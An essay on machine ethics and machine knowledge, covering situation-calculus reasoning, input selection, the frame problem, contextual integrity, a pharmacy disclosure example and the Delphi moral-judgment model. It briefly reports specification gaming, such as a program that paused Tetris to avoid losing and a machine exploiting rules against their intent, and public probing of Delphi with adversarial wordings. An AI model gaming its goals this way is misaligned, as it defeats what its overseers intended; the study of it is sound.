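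In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised a test that suits this view. They gave a range of language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the prompts and used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

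This is good evidence that strong models act as if they had fairly steady beliefs about such questions. It will not persuade anyone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour. It also leaves open what has the beliefs, because the inferred degree of belief changed as a model reasoned about a case, so two conversations with the same model could end in different beliefs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the model's sentence about desogestrel is neither true nor false, although a person who reads it can still gain a true belief and even knowledge. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod defends the opposite view, using Ruth Millikan's theory that words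 refer to things because of the function they perform. He argues that a model's words can refer because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that even if Grindrod is right, his argument does not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, so it gives no reason to ascribe a mind to the model.

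The dispute may matter little when a pharmacist consults the model, because she can check the answer and come to know it herself. It matters more when the system answers the caller directly and nobody at the pharmacy has any belief about the case.

### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

Designers of ethical machines can set this dispute aside by defining knowledge formally. Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, use a logical language in which actions lead from one situation to another. At any moment, several situations may be compatible with the agent's information. The agent knows a proposition if it is true in all of them:

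Knows(P, s) if and only if P holds in every situation s′ such that K(s′, s).

Here K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s considers s′ possible. Sensing adds to the agent's knowledge by ruling situations out.

In one of their examples, an autonomous car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It can drive straight on or swerve into a side road on the left. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car has no information about them. It can also sense what is on the left before it chooses. If we allow just two possibilities for the side road, these are the deaths that would result:

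| Situation | Straight on | Swerve left |
|---|---|---|
| Side road empty | 1 | 0 |
| Two people in the side road | 1 | 2 |

The car's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. At first, both situations are compatible with its information. The pedestrian ahead is present in both, so the car knows about him. It does not know whether the side road is empty.
2. Neither action is better in both situations. If the odds were even, each action would cost one life on average, so probabilities would not settle the matter either.
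3. The car senses left and detects two people. This rules out the first situation.
4. The car now knows that swerving would kill two people, so it drives straight on and kills one. If it had found the side road empty, it would have swerved and killed nobody.

Pagnucco and colleagues offer several ways for the car to choose between actions once it has this knowledge. One compares only the final outcomes, another considers every sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a third gives priority to actions that duty requires. In later work, Limarga, Song and colleagues use the same calculus to check whether a whole plan is ethically permissible.

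The definition makes knowledge easy to compute, but what an agent "knows" is sure to be true only if the actual situation is among those it considers possible. If a programmer left out the possibility of a cyclist in the side road, or if the sensor is faulty, the car may rule out every situation except a false one and count as knowing it. The definition also doesn't require the car's information to be justified, so Devitt's soldier would count as knowing about the civilians as long as the false feed had ruled out an empty street.

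The definition also treats every remaining possibility alike, however improbable. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) assigns probabilities to the facts a machine does not know. It imagines a hospital robot that looks after three patients in separate rooms. The robot knows where it is, how much power it has and who has called, but not whether a caller wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. The designers deliberately withhold this information because patients who could state their own priority would be tempted to claim the highest one every time. The robot therefore uses the probability of each task to pick the action with the highest expected utility.

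Baum and colleagues do not think this is enough. Suppose the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. If it helps him, it will not have enough power to reach its charger, and several other patients will probably need resuscitation later. The sum may favour abandoning him and going to recharge, but some ethicists would say the robot ought to save him, and people who saw it drive away would stop trusting it. Baum and colleagues therefore add moral principles that restrict what the robot may do. These principles concern the actual state of the world, regardless of what the robot knows, so the robot has fact-relative duties that it must try to fulfil with partial knowledge.

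### Which facts should a machine be able to get?

The car in the example senses what is on its left without any drawback. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, argues that extra information usually has drawbacks. The input-selection problem is to decide which inputs a machine needs to make sufficiently certain ethical decisions, and which of those inputs are acceptable given the harm that using them may do.

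Lundgren first imagines a machine that applies the correct moral theory perfectly. Suppose three factors, A, B and C, can matter morally, but the machine can detect only A and B. If two situations differ only in C, the machine will treat them as equivalent although they are not. Its reasoning contains no mistake, so checking it would not reveal what is missing.

He illustrates this with an example common in writing about self-driving cars, in which a car must hit either a child or a grandmother. Suppose the car should spare a grandmother over a child, but a child over any other adult. If it cannot distinguish grandmothers from other adults, it will spare the child, which is the right decision given its information but the wrong one given all the facts.

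The obvious remedy is to give the car better input. It could use its cameras to look for old women, but some grandmothers are young and some old women have no grandchildren. Facial recognition linked to a database of families might work much better, but it would also make every car part of a surveillance system, monitoring people who never agreed to it and could not avoid it by refusing to buy the car.

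Lundgren discusses four costs of adding inputs:

- **Money.** Sensors and data processing have to be paid for.
- **Transparency.** A larger and more complex model is usually harder for people to understand, which makes it harder to contest its decisions or find out what went wrong.
- **Privacy.** Even data that seem harmless can reveal sensitive facts. Researchers have used people's "likes" on Facebook to predict their political leaning, their sexuality and whether their parents separated.
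- **Time.** A machine that has to process more information may reach a deadline with a worse answer than it would have reached with less.

A chess program can take in the whole board without harming anyone. But using other inputs often involves trade-offs, so the choice of inputs is part of the ethics of a machine's decisions. Someone usually makes that choice before the machine handles its first case.

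Lundgren accepts that this is partly an engineering problem, but engineers can't optimise a system until someone decides how much uncertainty is acceptable and how much privacy to give up to reduce it. For example, how fast a car may drive depends on how reliably it must recognise pedestrians in time.

He cites an accident in Arizona in which an automated test car killed a 49-year-old woman. Investigators concluded that the probable cause was the human operator being distracted by her phone, but the system had also failed. It classified the woman first as a vehicle, then as something else and then as a bicycle, and did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the crash.

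The accident suggests one way for a machine to respond when facts are missing. The changing classifications were evidence that the system had not identified what was in front of it, and a car could slow down whenever its classifications keep changing, without first working out what it has missed. A pharmacy system could check for an empty consent field or for two records that contradict each other. But it cannot check a field that nobody created, so if the software has nowhere to record that a customer is afraid of someone at home, her file can look complete without that information.

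### The frame problem

A machine that has all the facts still has to find those that bear on its decision. This difficulty grew out of a narrower problem in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and named the frame problem. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* properties that might change, a programmer could need as many as *n* × *m* such statements. For a hundred actions and a thousand properties, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

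Logicians have since found compact ways to state that an action changes only certain things and leaves everything else unchanged. Raymond Reiter developed one for the situation calculus, and Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended it to knowledge. Pagnucco and colleagues build on the extended version, which lets the car infer that sensing to its left changes what it knows but does not move the pedestrians.

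Daniel Dennett presented a broader version of the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The second robot is built to work out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can also tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences so that it can ignore them.

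The third robot fails because sorting facts by relevance takes time too. In the pharmacy, a machine that examined every fact in the woman's file and every consequence of answering would never reply. People seem to go straight to the few facts that matter, and it is hard to explain how they find them without examining the rest.

Language models have changed this problem considerably. Nobody has to give them an explicit rule that things on a wagon move with it, and a current model can answer a question about the wagon without first considering the colour of the walls. Training adjusts the model so that some parts of a text affect its output more than others, which removes much of the explicit sorting of relevant from irrelevant facts that defeated Dennett's third robot.

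However, this doesn't guarantee that the model has considered everything relevant. A logic-based program can sometimes prove, given its assumptions, that a fact makes no difference. A language model offers no such proof, and readers may not be able to tell from its fluent answer that it overlooked a fact. Even if training makes a model good at finding relevant facts in general, the model may still be poor at finding morally relevant ones. The model is also limited to the information it has. Lundgren notes that in machine learning generally, even a surprising solution requires information from which the machine can predict the property in question.

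Instructions can leave out important facts too. Lundgren mentions a program that was given the goal of not losing at Tetris, a game that nobody can win, and that paused the game. Its programmer had assumed that playing meant continuing to play, but the goal did not include this.

### Contextual integrity

One way to narrow the search is to work out in advance which kinds of fact matter to a given kind of decision. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy does this for decisions about sharing information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting, not simply on whether it is kept secret. A patient freely tells her doctor about an illness, but she has good reason to complain if the doctor tells her employer.

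Each setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom. On Nissenbaum's account, stating such a norm fully takes five parameters:

| Parameter | In the telephone call | A difference that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | The woman | The caller is asking about his own prescription |
| Sender | The pharmacy | A friend, who has no professional duty of secrecy |
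| Recipient | A man who says he is her husband | A former partner, or a paramedic |
| Type of information | The name of her monthly medicine | The price of a cough syrup |
| Transmission principle: the terms on which the information may pass | In confidence, unless she agrees | She agreed last week, or she needs emergency treatment |

This lets a machine notice certain gaps. If it cannot tell who the recipient is or whether the woman agreed, its description of what it is about to do is incomplete, and it can identify what to ask. The parameters also apply to a refusal, which passes on information if it reveals that she is a customer. The theory covers the machine's own inputs too. When the pharmacy sends her file to the company that runs the language model, that company becomes a recipient, and she may not have agreed to that.

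A machine that works in several settings also has to know which norms apply. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, propose a reasoning cycle that adds contextual information in logical form so that the machine can account for changes in context. Someone or something still has to recognise each change and describe it correctly.

The five parameters don't include the woman's fear of her husband, so if she put him on the consent list under pressure, the machine could fill in all five and find nothing wrong. The established norms may also be bad. Where custom lets husbands manage their wives' medical affairs, telling him would be normal. Nissenbaum allows for this by assessing norms against people's interests, moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Women who expect a pharmacy to inform their husbands may stop going there, which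 defeats the purpose of a pharmacy. To recognize this, a machine would have to understand what pharmacies are for as well as fill in the parameters.

### The pharmacy call in numbers

Suppose the caller really is the husband, and the assistant is uncertain only about whether the woman agreed. Telling him is worth 10 if she did and −100 if she did not. Silence is worth 0. Asking her first costs 2 and ensures that the assistant then makes the right choice, which is to tell him if she agreed and to stay silent if she did not. If *p* is the probability that she agreed, the expected values are:

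- Telling: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100
- Asking first: 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2
- Silence: 0

Asking is better than silence if 10*p* − 2 > 0, which means that *p* is above 0.2. It is better than telling if 10*p* − 2 > 110*p* − 100, which means that *p* is below 0.98. Asking is therefore best when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.98.

| Probability that she agreed | Telling | Asking first | Silence | Best option |
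|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −89 | −1 | 0 | Silence |
| 0.50 | −45 | 3 | 0 | Asking first |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Asking first |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 0 | Telling |

As with Jill's laboratory test, the assistant should find out more if the answer could prevent a serious mistake. Even if it is 95 percent confident, it should ask the woman first, although telling him would be better than silence if she could not be reached. Telling him without asking is best only if the chance of a mistake is below 2 percent, because a mistake would do 100 units of harm and the loss from asking is 2 units.

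The upper limit therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the medicine is for hay fever and telling him would merely be rude, the harm might be 5, and the assistant could tell him without asking once *p* was above 0.6. If the woman is in danger from him, the harm might be 10,000, and *p* would have to be above 0.9998. To choose among these figures, including the earlier −100, the assistant needs to know what the medicine does and whether she is afraid of him, and it may not know these things.

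The probability raises similar difficulties. Suppose the assistant is 99 percent sure that the woman agreed to let her husband know, but only 95 percent sure that the caller is her husband. If the two judgments are independent, the probability that she agreed to let this caller know is about 94 percent, so asking is again better than telling.

Asking may also do harm. If the couple share a telephone, the husband may read the assistant's question. If there is a one in ten chance of this when she has not agreed, and it does as much harm as telling him, the expected value of asking falls to 8*p* − 12(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 12. Asking is then better than silence only if *p* is above 0.6. At even odds, where asking had been the best option, the assistant should now say nothing, because the original calculation left out the shared telephone.

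Silence is worth 0 only if no paramedic is waiting for the answer. The list of options is also incomplete. The assistant could call the ambulance service back on a number it already has, or hand the call to the pharmacist. It could also give every unverified caller the same reply, which neither confirms nor denies that the person they ask about is a customer. This reply protects the woman from a former partner who is looking for her, but an assistant that compared only the original three options would miss it.

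A different objection is that no single scale can measure both the husband's convenience and the woman's safety. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) takes up this objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A holiday in Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but it does not follow that some number of apples is worth exactly one holiday. A strict rule against disclosure without consent would avoid the comparison. But if the rule forbids any risk of a breach, the assistant can almost never tell anyone anything. If it allows a small risk, someone has to set the limit, and setting it according to the benefits of disclosure requires the same comparison that the rule was meant to avoid.

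Kolker and colleagues rank outcomes in classes, so that nothing in a lower class can outweigh anything in a higher one. They then apply Hansson's method of imagining each possible future and asking whether the decision would still seem defensible from there. An assistant that had asked first and annoyed the woman could defend its decision by pointing to the risk. Telling a dangerous husband in order to save two minutes would be harder to defend. The method avoids measuring her safety and his convenience on one scale, but their program relies on someone to supply the possible futures, so its analysis would include the shared telephone only if that person had included it.

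## Can a machine learn which facts matter morally?

In the pharmacy example, the couple's shared telephone matters because the woman is afraid of her husband. A programmer could add shared telephones to a list of things to check, but the next case may depend on a neighbour who collects the post or a receipt that names the drug. Many adults would notice these dangers without a list. Knowing how people acquire moral knowledge helps us judge whether a machine could learn to do the same.

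### Where people get moral knowledge

Intuitionists such as W. D. Ross held that some moral principles are self-evident. On this view, a mature person who thinks carefully about promising can see that promises create a duty, without inferring it from anything else. Other philosophers compare moral knowledge to perception. In an example from Gilbert Harman, someone turns a corner and sees a group of youths pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. She seems to see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman contrasted this with scientific observation. When a physicist sees a vapour trail and thinks "there goes a proton", the proton helps explain the physicist's thought. But the passer-by's upbringing and psychology seem to explain her thought completely, whether or not the act really is wrong.

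John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgments about cases with their general principles and revise whichever seems less credible, until the two fit. An assistant who thinks that spouses should have no secrets might give up that principle after thinking about the frightened woman. People also learn from their upbringing and from moral testimony, which is what others tell them about moral questions. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and that arguments about ethics help only those who already have good habits. These sources can work together, since a good upbringing may make a person's intuitions reliable.

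In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), Sarah McGrath adopts the working hypothesis that people can gain and lose moral knowledge in any of the ways they do ordinary empirical knowledge. On this view, someone who can learn from a colleague that a drug causes drowsiness can also learn from a colleague that hiding this from a driver is wrong. If McGrath is right, a machine that can learn about drugs from its training texts faces no special barrier to gaining moral knowledge from them. But texts by slaveholders would mislead it about slavery, much as a faulty textbook would mislead it about doses.

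Moral beliefs also raise the problem of where justification stops. The assistant should not tell the husband, because telling him would endanger the woman, and endangering her is wrong because she would suffer, but someone can always ask for a further reason. Foundationalists think the chain ends in beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. Coherentists think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. In *Outline of a Contextualist Moral Epistemology*, Timmons argues instead that the chain may end in beliefs that need no justification in the given context. He quotes an interviewee who, when asked why lying is bad, replied that it just is. On his view, she may be believing responsibly, although people in a philosophy seminar could fairly ask her for a reason. Timmons distinguishes this view from the relativist claim that a belief is justified whenever it follows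 the norms of the believer's community, which he does not defend.

On Timmons's account, a machine would not have to prove its moral starting points, because people don't have to prove theirs. But a machine's context is hard to identify. The assumption that husbands may collect information for their wives might need no defence in one town and a lot of defence in another, and the same language model may answer callers in both.

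Some philosophers deny that there is any moral knowledge to learn. Non-cognitivists such as Ayer think moral judgments express attitudes instead of beliefs. Moral sceptics think nobody's moral beliefs are justified, and J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary moral claims are all false because they presuppose objective values that do not exist. If any of these views is right, people cannot teach a machine which facts really matter morally. They can still teach it which facts lead them to approve or disapprove, and check whether its verdicts are consistent. They would still want the pharmacy to protect the frightened woman. Most of the practical problem would therefore remain, though its solution would not count as moral knowledge.

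### Why moral relevance is hard to write down

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) describe an example from Plato's *Republic*. A man borrows a knife from a friend, who later returns in a rage and demands it back so that he can kill someone. People should normally return what they borrow, but the man should not return the knife in this case.

This could be an ordinary conflict, in which the friend's ownership is still a reason to return the knife but the danger outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy argues that context can also stop a fact from being a reason. Suppose I borrow a book from you and then discover that you stole it from the library. Normally, having borrowed it from you would give me a reason to return it to you, but Dancy thinks that in this case it gives me none. A feature that usually counts in favour of an act can even count against it. The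 pleasure an act gives usually makes it better, but if a crowd enjoys watching an execution, the crowd's pleasure makes the event worse.

Dancy supports this view, called holism about reasons, with a comparison to reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy sees no ground for expecting moral reasons to depend less on context. He concludes that moral thought does not depend on general principles, a position known as moral particularism.

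In the pharmacy, the fact that the caller is the woman's husband counts for telling him if she is in bed with flu and has sent him, and against it if she fears him. A program that gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the weights cannot represent this. Suppose that telling the woman's sister is worth 5 whether or not the woman fears her husband, and that telling the husband is worth 5 if she does not fear him and −100 if she does. The program starts from a base value of 5. To value telling the sister correctly, it must give the woman's fear a weight of zero. To value telling a husband she does not fear correctly, it must also give "the caller is her husband" a weight of zero. It then values telling a husband she fears at 5 instead of −100.

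The programmer can fix this by adding a weight of −105 for the combination of the two facts. But forty yes-or-no facts form more than a trillion combinations, and if any of them might matter in its own way, nobody can write them all down.

John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Following Aristotle, he wrote that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. His teacher can give him another instruction, but he may misunderstand that too.

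Badea and Artus call this the interpretation problem and illustrate it with American football. Players once linked arms in a V-shape in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules allowed this "flying wedge", and it was very effective, but it was dangerous and made the game dull. Officials banned it to protect skill and flair, which the rules did not mention. A machine that followed the letter of its instructions could likewise find an effective strategy that they allow but that goes against their intent. The more the machine can do in the world, the more harm this could cause.

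### Does uncodifiable morality rule out moral machines?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) used these ideas to argue against autonomous weapons. John Danaher's essay *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

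They cite McDowell and Dancy for the claim that moral judgment cannot be codified, along with philosophers who accept moral principles but think that applying them takes judgment. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus for the claim that machines need a code. Dreyfus argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

Generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles, reject the second premise. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can allow for the same fact to count differently in different cases. "That you borrowed something from someone is a reason to return it to them, unless they stole it" is a general principle, and it gives the right result about the library book. Generalists can also describe the facts more precisely. Pleasure in cruelty may always count against an act, and innocent pleasure may always count in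 its favour. Dancy's examples therefore don't show that there are no true principles. Particularists expect every principle revised in this way to have another exception, but finding many exceptions doesn't prove that there will always be more.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people can learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new cases only if right acts share a pattern that could be described in non-moral terms. A follower of McDowell can reply that the pattern may be visible only to people who share certain concerns. If Jackson and his colleagues are right, however, the examples contain a pattern for a machine to learn, even if nobody can put it into words.

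That possibility also affects the first premise. "Codifiable" can mean that people could state the principles, or that some computer program could produce the judgments. McDowell and Dancy argue only that people could not state them. A trained neural network runs on a finite program and a very large set of numbers, which nobody can read as moral principles. If "codifiable" has the first meaning, the first premise is not well supported because, as Danaher objects, a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone first spelling out the rules. If it has the second meaning, the first premise is safe, but McDowell and Dancy do not show that no program could produce the judgments. The argument needs one meaning throughout, and neither meaning leaves both premises well supported.

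Purves and his colleagues have a further objection that does not depend on codes: a weapon that cannot respond to moral reasons would not act for the right reasons, much like a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war. They accept that such a weapon might make fewer mistakes than a human soldier. In a comparison that Danaher uses, the weapon picks the wrong target only 5 percent of the time, while a soldier with sound moral judgment does so 20 percent of the time. Purves and his colleagues consider their objection to using the weapon serious, but they think a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. In the terms used here, they think the machine can have moral performance without moral competence.

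### Rules or examples

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 48 designs for ethical machines. It uses the standard categories of top-down systems, which start from a moral theory or rules; bottom-up systems, which learn from data; and hybrids. The pharmacy program with a written consent list is top-down, so people can read its rules, but it cannot respond to details that the rules leave out. A bottom-up system can respond to such details, but it also learns the faults in its examples.

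Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give two reasons for preferring examples to rules. First, rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and abstract rules often don't settle which should give way. Second, researchers who write the rules have to rely heavily on their own values, whereas a large collection of other people's judgments reduces the researchers' influence. They still have some influence because they choose whose judgments to collect, about which situations, and how to combine them.

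They trace their approach to Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for patterns in many people's judgments about cases. He later argued that philosophers need to use principles of justice to correct such patterns, because prejudices can be widespread too.

### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi to the public in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it to predict how people would judge everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets. Most of the annotators were educated white Americans. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) note that all the source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, including a forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

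The researchers started with T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, in a version that had further training on common-sense questions. Moral judgments often need such knowledge. Nobody can judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin without knowing what electricity does. They then trained the model on pairs of a situation *s* and a recorded judgment *j*. Talat and colleagues infer that this training made the following sum as large as possible:

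Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*)

Here *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model assigns to judgment *j* given situation *s*. The sum is largest when the model makes the recorded judgments as probable as possible. Talat and colleagues argue that even if the training works perfectly, the model can only imitate the population that supplied the judgments.

Delphi imitated crowdworkers' moral judgments well, matching their verdicts on 92.8 percent of unseen examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, matched 60.2 percent, or 82.8 percent when its prompt included sample judgments. Its successor, GPT-4, matched 79.5 percent without samples. Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the GPT models, it was trained specifically on the Norm Bank.

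Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Whenever an added detail changed people's judgment, it moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5 percent of cases.

Members of the public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many tried to find wordings that would make it err. In Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies reported the verdicts below about religion and robots, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reported those about Christmas presents.

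| Wording | Verdict | Changed wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear to save a child | Okay | Killing a bear to please a child | Wrong |
| Telling a Christian that God does not exist | Okay | Telling a Muslim that God does not exist | Wrong |
| Becoming a cyborg | Acceptable | Becoming a robot | Bad |
| Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children | Okay | Spending $15 billion on them | Wasteful |

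The verdict on the bear should change, because the purpose of killing it matters. A verdict that changes when "Christian" is replaced with "Muslim" is much harder to defend. The verdicts on presents are odd because Delphi accepted $15 million so easily, not because it drew a line somewhere. A good score on ordinary examples had not shown which differences the model was responding to.

Jiang and colleagues examined this kind of bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2 percent. "Have the right" can describe how the world is, so Delphi's answers may partly have reflected the fact that poor people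 are often denied their rights. Talat and colleagues found a similar confusion in its answer that it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is a matter of health rather than morality.

Talat and colleagues also argue that a system that tells people what is wrong sets a norm, even if its makers meant only to describe opinion. An average of opinions, in their view, is no substitute for ethics, which develops through debate and dissent. Majority opinion need not even be consistent. Suppose three people agree that the pharmacy may tell the husband only if he is entitled to know and telling him is harmless:

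| | Is he entitled to know? | Is it harmless? | May the pharmacy tell him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A machine trained to match the majority on each question would learn all three answers, though none of the three people has reasons that would support all three together.

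By 2025, Jiang and colleagues had tried two remedies. First, annotators reviewed Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration and corrected the wrong ones. After the model was trained further on the reviewed answers, its responses conflicted with 0.7 percent of the human rights statements, down from 1.3 percent. The second remedy was a hybrid system that checked Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and chose the judgment that best resolved any contradictions. It did 3.7 percent better on morally extreme queries designed to elicit wrong answers and 2 percent worse on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. They recommended combining learning from examples with rules that correct for shared prejudice.

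### Right only by luck?

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that systems like Delphi cannot have moral knowledge, even when they are right. A purely data-driven system's moral beliefs depend entirely on its training data. Opposite data would have produced the opposite beliefs just as readily, so if its beliefs are true, they are true by epistemic luck.

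Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 15 hours it had both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down the same day.

As a remedy, Olson proposes basic moral principles that training data cannot override, together with a test based on research in child psychology. Young children tend to treat hitting someone as wrong whatever the teacher says, but accept that a teacher could change the dress code. A machine would first train on correct judgments, then on a second set with the judgments reversed. After the second round, it should change its judgments about clothes but not about hitting people.

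The luck argument also applies to people. If the pharmacy assistant had grown up among the slaveholders Rosen describes, she would probably have accepted slavery. If this makes her true beliefs lucky, very few people have moral knowledge. But epistemologists distinguish luck in how someone comes to be able to know something from luck in whether their belief is true. A student who happens to get an excellent chemistry teacher is lucky, but she still learns chemistry. James's belief was true by luck, because his evidence came from a robot and had nothing to do with the real dog.

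Nozick's test does little to show which kind of luck a machine has. Applying it means working out what the machine would believe if cruelty were not wrong, and most philosophers who believe in moral truths think that basic ones like this could not have been false. It is more useful to ask how easily the same way of learning could have led to false beliefs about similar matters. Tay could easily have gone wrong, since it copied whoever wrote to it. A model whose developers chose good examples because they knew them to be good is more like the chemistry student. It would be learning by something close to testimony, which McGrath counts as a source of moral knowledge. Delphi falls between the two, since its annotators were probably reliable about helping friends and much less so about groups they knew little about.

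A different weakness of Olson's test is that a system can pass the retraining part just by resisting change. If a programmer fixed the principle that wives must obey their husbands, the system would pass because no amount of new data would shift it. The test could require the fixed principles to be correct, but then someone has to know which ones are. Olson concedes a version of this worry, that a machine might hold its principles only because its makers said so, much as a believer might follow a command only because God gave it. We also don't know whether people would pass, since, as Olson notes, putting a person through millions of false examples would take years or even lifetimes.

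Part of the objection still holds, because people sometimes use what they have learned to criticise the people who taught them. Some abolitionists grew up among slaveholders and applied to slaves the same principles of liberty that their neighbours claimed for themselves. A system trained only to predict the popular verdict is not trained to depart from it, even where that verdict conflicts with principles that the same people accept. This counts against Delphi more than against language models in general, whose training texts also include arguments against majority opinion. Such a model can produce both the abolitionist's argument and the slaveholder's, so it still needs some way to tell which is better.

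### Does moral learning need a human form of life?

Joris Graff, in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), argues that neither rules nor examples can give a machine full moral sensitivity. Rules are too rigid for the variety of things that can matter morally. Examples can be generalised in many ways, and a machine may pick the wrong one because it does not share the activities and reactions that people have in common, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. For instance, most pupils who learn to add 2 write 1002 after 1000, although the examples they have seen do not force them to. On this view, they do so because they share a sense of what counts as continuing in the same way.

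Suppose a machine studies a hundred calls in which pharmacists refused to tell an angry husband what medicine his wife was taking. It might learn to refuse men, loud callers or anyone who rings after six o'clock, since all these rules could fit the examples. A human trainee would probably think of the danger to the wife, even if nobody had mentioned it. The trainee's sense of what the calls have in common clearly does not come from the recordings alone, though whether it requires feelings or a life of her own is a separate question.

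Some of Delphi's mistakes fit Graff's account. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi could misjudge queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". People rarely write down that new jobs do not make up for genocide, because hardly anyone needs to be told. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports similar trouble with excuses for breaking the law, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Other mistakes need a different explanation. Delphi called it "normal" to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive. An American visitor, who has a human form of life but not an Indian one, might make the same mistake.

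Human learners do not rely on examples alone either. If a child is told not to hit her brother and thinks biting him is allowed, an adult corrects her. People can correct machines too, and corrections to Delphi removed nearly half of its errors about human rights. Badea and Artus start from the same ideas in Wittgenstein as Graff but are more hopeful. They suggest showing machines how to act instead of only telling them, so that they learn to interpret rules in light of human values.

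Language models pose a larger problem for Graff's argument. Their training texts record a great deal of the human form of life, including how people complain, apologise, make excuses and forgive each other. From these texts, models have acquired a broad moral vocabulary and an ability to judge many cases, without being given a complete set of moral rules. Delphi reached 86.9 percent accuracy with only a thousandth of its moral training data, which suggests that its earlier training on text and common-sense questions had already taught it much of what it needed. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the groups that had annotated its data. It had generalised much as those people would, with the same limitations.

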